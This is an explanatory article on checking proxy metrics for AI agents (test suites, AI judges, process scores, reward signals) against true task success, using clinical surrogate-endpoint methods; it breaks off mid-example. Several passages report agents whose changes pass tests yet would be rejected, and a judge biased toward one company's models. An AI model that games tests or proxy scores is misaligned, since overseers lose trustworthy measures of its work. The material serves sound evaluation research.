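# Validating proxy metrics against true task success in AI agent evaluation

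## What a proxy metric is and what it must stand in for

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands or clicking through web pages. People who build or buy an agent want to know how often it succeeds, but success is usually hard to observe. Evaluators therefore use a proxy metric, which is a measurement that is easier to observe and stands in for success. Examples are the share of attempts that pass a test suite and the share that another language model judges successful.

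Coding agents supply a well-known case. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real issue from a public Python project, often a bug report, and lets it edit the code. A program then runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a change passes only if it repairs the failing tests and breaks none of the others. A maintainer of the project, one of the people who decide what enters its code, may still send a passing change back: it leaves part of the problem unsolved, or damages something that no test covers, or ignores the project's standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) puts the share of passing changes that maintainers would turn away at roughly half, for agents from 2024 and 2025. (METR is a research organisation that measures AI capabilities; a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

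METR's study uses the test result as the proxy and the maintainer's acceptance as the true success, meaning the outcome a study is really trying to measure. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) examines customer-service agents and treats a benchmark's own check, mostly of the final state of a database, as true success. The same sort of check can therefore be the proxy in one study and the true success in another, so a figure for a proxy's accuracy means little unless the reader knows which outcome the study counted as true success.

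### The kinds of proxy

Evaluations usually score an agent run, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, including every step it took. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends a run by saying it has booked a flight. The reservation may not exist in the airline's database, and an automated check, which is code that decides pass or fail, can look it up. Such checks are fast and repeatable, but brittle. On one flight-booking problem, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed the check even though it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen.

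An AI judge is a language model that scores an agent's output or run. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built one to score agents that operate a web browser. Their judge writes criteria from the task before it sees the run, then picks out the screenshots relevant to each criterion. Finally, it decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

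The same judge also produces a process score, which rates how the agent worked rather than what it delivered. The score is the points earned on the criteria that apply, divided by the points available. An agent that finds the right product but can't log in because it has no password gets full marks for process, although the user has bought nothing. A run can also succeed despite a poor process. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored 1,136 coding runs that had passed their tests and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", which had problems such as blind retries and missing verification. The cut-off is based on the threshold that best separated passing from failing runs in a pilot set, so a Lucky Pass is roughly a passing run that scored like a failing one.

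For these reasons, a process score is a poor substitute for the outcome, though it may add useful information. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) tests whether such a score still helps predict a later consequence of the run, hidden from both agent and judge, once the outcome and the cost are known. The score did not detectably improve the prediction with any of four judge models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, but it did with a 32-billion-parameter judge on the same runs.

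A reward signal is the score that training pushes an agent to increase. *ProCredit* (2026), a training method, gives a run 1 if it passes every acceptance check for its task and 0 otherwise, then adds a constant c times the run's progress on a subset of those checks. Any successful run therefore outscores any failed run on the same task by at least 1, however large c is. If the agent can complete the task with certainty, the behaviour that maximises the score also maximises success. Otherwise, training may give up some chance of success in exchange for partial completion, at a rate set by c. Even a carefully designed reward therefore matches its target only under certain conditions, and the target here is itself a set of automated checks.

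### Why true success is costly to observe

Measuring true task success mostly takes experts' time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed more than an hour on average to grade each comparison between pieces of work. METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour. They came from three of the twelve projects in the benchmark it studied. Rosset and colleagues kept their two human-labelled sets to 140 and 106 runs because expert annotation is expensive.

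Expert review is expensive, and its results are still noisy. METR's maintainers, who did not know where each change came from, accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another.

Other outcomes take time to observe. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent. An AI judge can rule within seconds on whether a reply resolves the customer's request under company policy. The true outcome is whether the problem stays solved, with no hand-off to a human and no renewed contact within seven days. A team that revises its prompt every day will have changed it again before those seven days are over.

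### Measures of agreement

Three measures compare a proxy's pass/fail results with the known true outcomes of the same runs. Sensitivity is the share of true successes that the proxy passes. Specificity is the share of true failures that it fails. Precision is the share of passed runs that are true successes.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 400 truly succeed, and the proxy has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80.

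| | True success | True failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| Proxy fails | 40 | 480 | 520 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The proxy passes 480 runs, of which 360 are real successes, so its precision is 75%. An evaluator who reads off the pass rate will report 48% for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time. The general relation is

observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

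and here 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.48.

An imperfect judge overstates low true success rates and understates high ones, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. False passes come only from failed runs, so they outnumber wrongly rejected successes when failures are common and are outnumbered when most runs succeed. The two errors cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]. For the proxy in the example, that is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds. An agent with a true rate of 90% would get a reported rate of 83%.

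The proxy also shrinks differences between versions of an agent. The formula is linear, with a slope of sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.70, so a true improvement of ten points shows up as seven. This holds only if the proxy has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions.

Precision depends on the success rate of the runs as well as on the proxy. If the same proxy is used on harder tasks, where only 100 of 1,000 runs succeed, it passes 90 of the successes and 180 of the 900 failures. Its precision falls from 75% to 33%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Precision measured on one benchmark therefore can't be assumed to hold on another with a different success rate.

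Many evaluations report none of these quantities and give raw agreement instead, the share of cases on which proxy and reference coincide. In the example that is 840 out of 1,000, or 84%. Some of it would arise by luck. A proxy that passed 48% of runs at random would agree with the truth on 0.48 × 0.40 + 0.52 × 0.60, or 50.4%, of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes this out:

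kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The example gives 0.336/0.496, about 0.68.

Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 AI judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers, and found raw agreement 33 to 41 points above kappa for every judge. Agreement of about 85% corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance alone does not quite explain this gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would still give a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably has to do with ties, which Norman and colleagues left out of the raw figure.

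Kappa can also mislead, because it falls sharply when one label dominates and chance agreement rises. *AdversaBench* (2026) traces this paradox to Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990). On the harder tasks above, the proxy still agrees with the truth 81% of the time, but its kappa drops from 0.68 to 0.40.

Kappa also doesn't show which way a proxy errs. Rosset and colleagues replaced the language model in an older judge for web agents with a newer one, and kappa on their set of 140 runs rose from 0.31 to 0.43. Specificity rose from 0.55 to 0.90, but sensitivity fell from 0.76 to 0.56, so the updated judge rejected nearly half of the true successes. Whether the change is an improvement depends on what the judge is used for.

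Some proxies give a score on a scale without a fixed pass mark. The usual measure of how well they work is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For a pass/fail proxy, the AUC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.85 in the example. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a proxy with a high AUC can still have a badly placed pass mark and a misleading pass rate.

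### Four claims about a proxy

Schultzberg separates four meanings of "the judge is validated." Each is a claim about a different unit and needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Unit | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy agrees with people on single outputs | One output | Proxy verdicts and human labels on the same outputs |
| It ranks different systems as people do | One system | Proxy scores and human-based scores for a range of systems |
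| It predicts the outcome for the same user or run (individual-level surrogacy) | One user or run | Proxy and true outcome, both recorded for the same users or runs |
| Its changes predict changes in the outcome (trial-level surrogacy) | One intervention, such as a new prompt or model | Many past interventions, each with a measured effect on the proxy and on the outcome |

Evaluators usually collect evidence for the claims about single outputs and about rankings, but a metric can support one of these claims without supporting the other. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges decide 4,000 comparisons between chatbot answers on which users had already voted. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only weakly with the voters on single comparisons (a kappa of 0.30), yet it put 34 of the 36 possible pairs among nine systems in the same order as the votes did (a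 rank correlation, Kendall's tau, of 0.89). GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and ordered only 21 pairs as the votes did (a tau of 0.17). Disagreements unrelated to which system wrote the answer average out over the roughly 120 comparisons behind each pair, but a bias towards one company's systems does not, and GPT-6 Luna favoured Anthropic's systems far more than the voters did. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Han and Kim predicted that rankings would hold up despite low agreement, but the median tau was 0.67, below their threshold of 0.8.

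A proxy can also rank systems well largely because the systems differ widely in true success. Bodhwani and colleagues compared an AI judge's ranking of 25 agent configurations with the benchmark's check of task success and found a rank correlation of 0.94. But when two agents' true success rates differed by less than ten points, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 31% of pairs, compared with under 1% for pairs far apart. The 31% is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 50%), but a developer choosing between two candidate versions typically faces a close pair.

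The same study shows that an AI judge can match human ratings closely and still be useless as a proxy for success, if the humans were rating something else. Three people read 150 conversations and scored how satisfied the customer would be. Two AI judges reproduced those scores well, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. But the scores were unrelated to success. The agent failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the conversations the raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, and the raters' scores predicted success with an AUC of 0.44. On the full set of conversations, an AI judge that imitated a shopper and saw only the dialogue had an AUC of 0.49. A judge that also saw the agent's tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to check whether the task was resolved, reached 0.73.

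Schultzberg proves that individual-level and trial-level surrogacy can each hold without the other. Within any one version of the support agent, customers whose replies pass the judge may well be the ones whose problems stay solved. A new prompt could still raise the pass rate by making every reply sound more thorough, without solving more problems. Conversely, the judge might be very poor at identifying which customers got help, even if its average score rose and fell with the resolution rate from one version to the next. In ordinary offline testing, nobody can check the individual-level claim, because the judge scores replies to stored tasks while the outcome concerns live customers.

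A decision about whether to release a change depends on the trial-level claim, which is that a change's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on true success. A single past change cannot establish this claim, because its two effects may agree by chance. Medical statisticians met this problem first with surrogate endpoints such as tumour size, since a drug's effect on the tumour may not predict its effect on survival.

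## Criteria for surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

### The heart-drug trial

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. These people have a higher risk of sudden death. By the 1980s, several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them would prevent deaths.

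Patients could enter the trial between six days and two years after a heart attack if a portable monitor recorded at least six extra beats an hour. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) adds that the trial excluded people whose arrhythmia made them faint. According to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989), they tried three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on 2,309 recruits before randomising anyone, and checked the effect with a monitor. At least one drug suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 recruits (75%). Only these patients were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo, so a drug had already improved the surrogate in everyone being compared.

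After ten months on average, the results for encainide and flecainide were as follows.

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. By the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). Arrhythmia had killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so drugs that removed minor arrhythmias had produced more fatal ones. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so the rates of these milder harms did not indicate the higher risk of death. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths. They continued with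 moricizine in a second trial and stopped that early too. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial: first CAST ... then CAST-II* attributes that decision to too many cardiac deaths in the first two weeks on the drug and little chance of a long-term benefit.

Before CAST, doctors knew that extra beats predicted death and that the drugs removed extra beats, but it did not follow that the drugs would save lives. A surrogate's failure, like its success, is specific to particular drugs and patients. Yet according to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later extended the CAST result to many other heart conditions for which the trial had supplied no data.

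### The Prentice criteria

In 1989, the year of CAST's preliminary report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter definition of "surrogate" in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Under his definition, a variable is a surrogate if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the variable is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Other contributors to the same journal issue mostly wanted a clear correlation with the true endpoint, backed by a biological rationale.

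Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice's main criterion concerns death rates over time, but Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, give a simpler form for an outcome that either happens or doesn't:

P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S)

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. To see why this delivers what Prentice wanted, split the outcome rate under each treatment by surrogate value:

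P(T = 1 | Z) = sum over s of P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

The criterion removes Z from the first factor. If the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, Z drops out of the second factor as well, so the outcome rate is the same under every treatment.

The reverse inference, from an effect on S to an effect on T, also requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, so that P(T = 1 | S) ≠ P(T = 1). This is enough for a surrogate with two values. With three or more, changes can cancel out, as *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) shows with invented data. The outcome occurs in 20% of patients with a low surrogate value, 50% with a middle value and 80% with a high one, whether or not they are treated. Of 500 untreated patients, 50 have a low value, 300 a middle one and 150 a high one. Treatment changes these numbers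 to 150, 100 and 250, but the outcome still occurs in 280 of the 500 patients because the 100 additional low values offset the 100 additional high ones.

Statisticians usually list four Prentice criteria: the treatment affects the surrogate (S), the treatment affects the true endpoint (T), S predicts T, and S captures the treatment's whole effect on T. The arrhythmias in CAST must have failed the last criterion. Extra beats raised the risk of death, so if the criterion had held, reducing them would have reduced deaths.

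The criterion requires treatments to affect the outcome only through the surrogate. For tumour shrinkage to replace survival, the treatments being compared can't differ in life-threatening side effects or in their effects on cancer elsewhere in the body. Prentice stressed that whether a surrogate is valid depends on the treatments. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, but hardly in a comparison of cholesterol-lowering drugs.

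Even a sensible surrogate can be hard to define in a way that meets the criteria. Prentice considered advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in screening trials. The definition of "advanced" has to be wide enough that cancers outside it almost never kill, but narrow enough that a woman with the diagnosis faces the same risk whether or not she had been screened. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogate endpoints in general, and pointed to a large prevention trial that had changed participants' blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from coronary heart disease.

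The main objection is that no trial can establish the last criterion. An analyst adjusts for the surrogate and tests whether any treatment effect remains. Finding none is consistent with the criterion, but a small trial will often find none even when a real effect remains. Freedman and colleagues call it a rather weak form of validation to conclude that the data are "not inconsistent" with the criterion.

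The other criteria are also problematic because they depend on statistically significant effects. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, point out that a trial in which the treatment did nothing can't count in favour of a surrogate, even if the surrogate correctly showed no effect. A trial of interferon for age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys sight, shows that the result can also depend on how vision is measured. When Buyse and Molenberghs recorded only whether patients had lost a given number of lines on an eye chart, interferon had a significant effect at six months (p = 0.018) and at one year (p = 0.026). When Molenberghs and colleagues used the change in the number of letters read, in nearly the same patients, neither effect was significant (p = 0.31 and 0.22), so the surrogate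 no longer passed the early criteria. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical authors, describe the criteria as conceptually important but "of limited usefulness in practice".

### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues wanted a measure of degree in place of a yes-or-no test. Estimate the treatment's effect on the true outcome, β. Estimate it again with the surrogate in the statistical model, and call the result β_S. The proportion explained is

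PE = (β − β_S) / β = 1 − β_S / β

If the surrogate carries the whole effect, nothing remains after adjustment and PE is 1. If adjustment changes nothing, PE is 0.

Their example was a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine in 3,806 middle-aged men, who took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. In the placebo group, 8.8% had a heart attack or died from coronary heart disease, compared with 6.9% in the drug group. The drug's effect was −0.261 on the log-odds scale and shrank to −0.131 after adjustment for cholesterol at one year, so cholesterol explained about half of the effect. The 95% interval for that proportion ran from 0.07 to 5.91, which indicates a problem because a proportion cannot exceed 1.

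One problem is that PE is imprecise, because its denominator is the drug's estimated effect, which was only about twice its standard error. Freedman and colleagues considered a study in which the surrogate carries the whole treatment effect and that effect is four standard errors. They calculated that the study would have at most a 92% chance of showing that the surrogate explains at least half of the effect, and at most a 25% chance of showing that it explains at least three quarters. Prevention trials seldom produce effects as large as four standard errors.

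But more data would not make PE a true proportion, because PE can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when a treatment prevents deaths in one way and causes them in another. Suppose a cancer drug prevents six deaths per 100 patients by shrinking tumours and causes two through its toxicity. The net effect, β, is −4. Adjusting for tumour size leaves only the toxicity, so β_S is +2 and PE is 1.5. If another drug causes two deaths by letting tumours grow and prevents six in some other way, β is still −4, but β_S is −6 and PE is −0.5.

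Molenberghs and colleagues found a further defect. For outcomes on a continuous scale, they show that

PE = λ × ρ × α / β

Here α is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and ρ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among patients on the same treatment. The term λ is the ratio of the outcome's spread to the surrogate's spread among those patients, and it has no bearing on how good the surrogate is. If a treatment raises S and T by the same amount and ρ is 1, a patient's treatment and surrogate value together predict the outcome without error. But PE still equals λ, which could be 0.5 or 3.

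The proportion of a treatment effect that a surrogate explains also depends on the scale used to measure the effect. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the surrogate explains 50% of an effect measured in log odds and 73% of the same effect measured in excess odds. Newer methods estimate the direct and indirect effects of a treatment separately, but their results still depend heavily on the analyst's choices. Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, applied such methods to a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug, with amyloid in the brain as the surrogate for cognitive decline. The drug had shown no benefit. The estimated effects through amyloid were close to zero, but the width of their confidence intervals varied by a factor of up to 17 across reasonable choices of measures and adjustments.

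### Principal surrogacy

Adjusting for the surrogate also raises a causal problem. Randomisation makes a trial's two groups comparable overall, but it doesn't make patients with the same surrogate value comparable across groups. If a patient on placebo has a regular heartbeat, it became regular without the drug. A patient on the drug with an equally regular heartbeat may have a much sicker heart, whose rhythm the drug is controlling. If more of the patients on the drug die, the cause may be the drug or the state of their hearts. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) notes that randomising the treatment does not remove other common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

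Frangakis and Rubin (2002) avoided the comparison by sorting patients on two values at once: the surrogate they would have without treatment, S(0), and the surrogate they would have with it, S(1). For a surrogate that is either 0 or 1 there are four types of patient. Two types have the same value either way, one type goes up with treatment, and one goes down. A patient's type is fixed before the trial begins, so a comparison of treated and untreated patients of the same type is fair. S is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no effect on the outcome in patients whose surrogate it would not change:

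P(T(1) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = s) = P(T(0) = 1 | S(0) = S(1) = s), for every s

where T(0) and T(1) are the outcomes without and with treatment. Manyara and colleagues call this requirement causal necessity. They list it together with a second one, that the surrogate should predict the outcome well in a future trial.

Nobody can observe a patient's type, because a patient on placebo reveals only S(0) and a patient on the drug reveals only S(1). Margueritte and colleagues likewise argue that even infinitely many randomised trials could not identify the link between a treatment's effect on a person's surrogate and its effect on that person's outcome. An analyst has to add assumptions, for instance that the drug never makes anyone's surrogate worse. Causal necessity places no limit on what happens to patients whose surrogate changes.

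### Evidence from many trials

Buyse and Molenberghs replaced PE with two simpler quantities. The relative effect, β/α, is the treatment's effect on the true outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. The adjusted association measures how closely the surrogate and the true outcome are related among patients on the same treatment. Predicting a new drug's benefit from the relative effect requires assuming that the ratio stays the same across trials, which a single trial can't test because it supplies only one ratio.

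Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, therefore drew on many trials. For patient j in trial i, the model is

S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + error
T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + error

Each trial has its own effect on the surrogate, α_i, and its own effect on the outcome, β_i. The μ terms are the trial's average values without treatment. Two measures follow. The individual-level R² is the squared correlation between the error terms:

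R²(individual) = σ_ST² / (σ_SS × σ_TT)

It shows how well a patient's surrogate predicts the same patient's outcome once differences between trials and treatments are gone. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β_i that the trial's surrogate results account for:

R²(trial) = 1 − Var(β_i | α_i, μ_Si) / Var(β_i)

A value of 1 means the effect on the surrogate exactly predicts the effect on the outcome. These measures correspond to individual-level and trial-level surrogacy, the two claims that Schultzberg distinguishes for AI judges. Molenberghs and colleagues computed them for five datasets.

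| Disease | Surrogate and true endpoint | PE (95% interval) | R² (trial) | R² (individual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | Vision at 6 months; vision at 1 year | 0.61 (−0.19 to 1.41) | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Ovarian cancer | Time to progression or death; survival | 1.34 (0.73 to 1.95) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Colorectal cancer | Time to progression or death; survival | 0.51 (−4.97 to 5.99) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
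| Schizophrenia, five trials | Symptom scale; doctor's overall impression | 0.81 (0.46 to 1.67) | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Schizophrenia, dosing trial | Symptom scale; doctor's overall impression | −0.94 (unbounded) | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The two approaches disagree on the ovarian data. Progression-free survival (time to progression or death) has the highest R² values in the table, but it fails the Prentice criteria because the treatment's effect on survival was not quite significant (p = 0.08). Its PE is also above 1. The dosing trial compared one daily dose of a drug with two and found no difference, so calculating PE means dividing by a number close to zero, while the R² measures still give usable results.

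Molenberghs and colleagues also left out one group of patients at a time and predicted its result from the rest. For a Danish ovarian cancer trial with 274 patients, they predicted an effect on survival of 0.17 on the model's scale, and the observed effect was 0.14. Even so, progression has little practical value as a surrogate in this disease. It can take years to appear, and death usually follows within months, so using it would hardly shorten the trial. In colorectal cancer, the same surrogate leaves over 40% of the variation in survival effects unexplained.

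The method's weakness is that it needs data from many trials. The ovarian data came from four trials, the colorectal data from two and the macular degeneration data from one. To get enough points, Molenberghs and colleagues mostly treated hospitals or individual investigators as separate trials, which gave them 50, 68 and 36 units for the three diseases. But hospitals in one trial all test the same drug. A high trial-level R² across them shows that the surrogate tracks that drug's effect from place to place, which is weaker evidence about a new drug with a different mechanism or new side effects. A later measure, the surrogate threshold effect, estimates how large an effect on the surrogate must be before a benefit is likely, which R² does not.

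### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) gave the name "surrogate paradox" to cases in which a treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. VanderWeele (2013) traced the paradox to three possible causes. The treatment may harm patients by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Something else may affect both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they are correlated even though changing the surrogate does little to the outcome. Or the treatment may raise the surrogate in people whose outcome doesn't depend on it and lower it in people whose outcome does.

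An invented example with 100 patients shows the last case. Let 1 be a good result, for both the surrogate and the outcome.

| Patients | Surrogate, untreated | Surrogate, treated | Outcome, untreated | Outcome, treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 whose outcome is always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 whose outcome equals their surrogate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number with a good result | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

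Without treatment, the surrogate and the outcome are perfectly correlated, since every patient with a surrogate of 1 has a good outcome and nobody else does. Treatment raises the share of patients with a surrogate of 1 from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share with a good outcome from 40% to zero.

The drug in this example has no hidden toxicity, because it affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Producing a good surrogate value in everyone by some other means would also yield 40 more good outcomes per 100 patients than producing it in nobody. Chen and colleagues call a surrogate consistent if the product of the treatment's effect on the surrogate and the surrogate's average effect on the outcome has the same sign as the treatment's effect on the outcome. The surrogate here is not consistent, because the product is 0.20 × 0.40 = +0.08 and the true effect is −0.40.

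Given data on both endpoints, testing Prentice's main criterion would reveal the problem, because untreated patients with a surrogate of 1 all do well and treated patients with a surrogate of 1 all do badly. Testing causal necessity would not reveal it. That condition concerns patients whose surrogate is unaffected by treatment, and it holds by default here because the treatment changes everyone's surrogate.

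This kind of reversal can't occur if the treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate value, a higher value never harms anyone, and the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. A trial that records only the surrogate can't confirm even the first condition, because a net rise of 20 percentage points could mean that 20 of every 100 patients improved and none got worse, or that 60 improved and 40 got worse.

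### The surrogate index

Economists face the same delay as medical researchers when they want to know how a training programme affects earnings ten years on. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures instead of searching for one good surrogate. Their method uses two sets of data. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and what happened in the short term, but the final outcome is still years away. In an older, observational data set, they know the short-term measures and the final outcome, but not who received the treatment. The surrogate index is the outcome that the older data predict for a person with given short-term measures S and background characteristics X:

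index(s, x) = E[T | S = s, X = x]

The researchers compute this prediction for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between treated and untreated people is the estimated long-term effect.

In a linear model, the predicted effect is a weighted sum of the effects on the surrogates. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose also that in the older data each extra point in mathematics goes with a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a rise of 0.3. The predicted effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The weights are estimated from the older data, so nobody has to guess how much each score matters.

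The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: within the experiment, treatment is as good as random once the analyst has adjusted for background characteristics. A randomised experiment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: Prentice's criterion holds for the short-term measures taken together, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome except through them.
- Comparability: people with the same short-term measures and background have the same distribution of outcomes in both data sets.

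Using many measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because one measure may capture a causal path that another misses, but it remains a strong assumption. For example, smaller classes might raise later earnings by improving children's behaviour, which test scores don't fully measure. Researchers can't detect such a gap from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

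Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a California job-training experiment that had already followed people in four places for nine years. They treated Riverside as the new experiment and hid its long-term results. They used Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego as the older data and hid who had received training. Their estimate from six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments came close to Riverside's actual nine-year effect on employment, and its standard error was 35% smaller than that of a direct estimate. The test covered only one programme in one state, and Athey and colleagues propose building a "library" of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

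Margueritte and colleagues observe that the index depends on patients' characteristics before treatment, which regulators generally don't accept as part of an endpoint because a drug company could use them to influence the result. But if the index leaves those characteristics out and they affect both the short-term measures and the outcome, the weights will reflect their influence as well as that of the measures.

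The same assumptions apply when an AI model makes the prediction. In *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) consider models that predict heart failure from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Such a model could score patients before and after treatment, long before anyone knows who will develop the disease. They argue that accurate prediction in untreated patients is not enough, because the treatment must change the risk through a mechanism that appears in the recording. In the case of CAST, a model trained on untreated patients with extra heartbeats would have wrongly predicted that encainide saves lives.

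### Accelerated approval

Regulators use surrogates despite these problems because patients with a fatal disease may not live to see the end of a survival trial. Under the accelerated approval programme that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created in 1992, a drug for a serious condition with no adequate treatment can enter the market based on its effect on a surrogate, such as tumour shrinkage, that experts think is likely to predict a real benefit. This approval is provisional. The manufacturer must still run confirmatory trials that measure how patients fare, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the benefit doesn't appear.

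Follow-up trials have confirmed the clinical benefit of some drugs approved on surrogate endpoints, but not others. The cholesterol drug simvastatin was on the market for about five years before a trial showed that it prevents cardiovascular disease, in patients who already had heart disease. The FDA approved bevacizumab for breast cancer because it delayed progression, but revoked the approval after later trials did not show that patients lived longer. Progression-free survival was also the surrogate that performed well in the ovarian data and much worse in colorectal cancer. Dean and colleagues note that many drugs with accelerated approval never reach full approval after trials with clinical endpoints.

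The programme has also let doubtful drugs reach patients. In June 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it clears amyloid from the brain, an unproven surrogate for clinical benefit. None of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee had recommended approval. The label covered all Alzheimer's patients, although the manufacturer had tested the drug only in people with early disease and mild symptoms.

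The FDA has also accepted an AI tool for a limited role, reading tissue samples in trials for a severe form of fatty liver disease. Dean and colleagues distinguish a model that measures an existing endpoint automatically, as this one does, from a model that predicts a later outcome. A measuring model is valid if it is accurate and the endpoint was already valid, while a predictive model needs evidence that the treatment works through something the model can detect.

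Patients and doctors must rely on a surrogate for less time if the confirmatory trial is already under way when the FDA grants accelerated approval, because the drug reaches full approval or withdrawal sooner. Starting the trial early does not appear to affect which of these outcomes occurs.

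## When a change in an evaluation score predicts a change in real outcomes

The medical methods that use many trials need many treatments, each with a measured effect on both the surrogate and the true outcome. Teams that maintain AI products can often collect such data. Whenever they revise a prompt or swap a model, they can score the old and new versions on the same stored tasks and run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to one version and compares the results. Schultzberg therefore treats each such intervention as a clinical trial. As in the medical model, α_i is intervention i's true effect on the surrogate, here the evaluation score, and β_i is its true effect on the outcome.

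Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. An AI judge scores its replies, and the true outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for seven days. The numbers are hypothetical, and all effects are in percentage points.

| | Evaluation score | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect of an intervention | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
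| Standard error of one measured effect | 1 | 0.3 |

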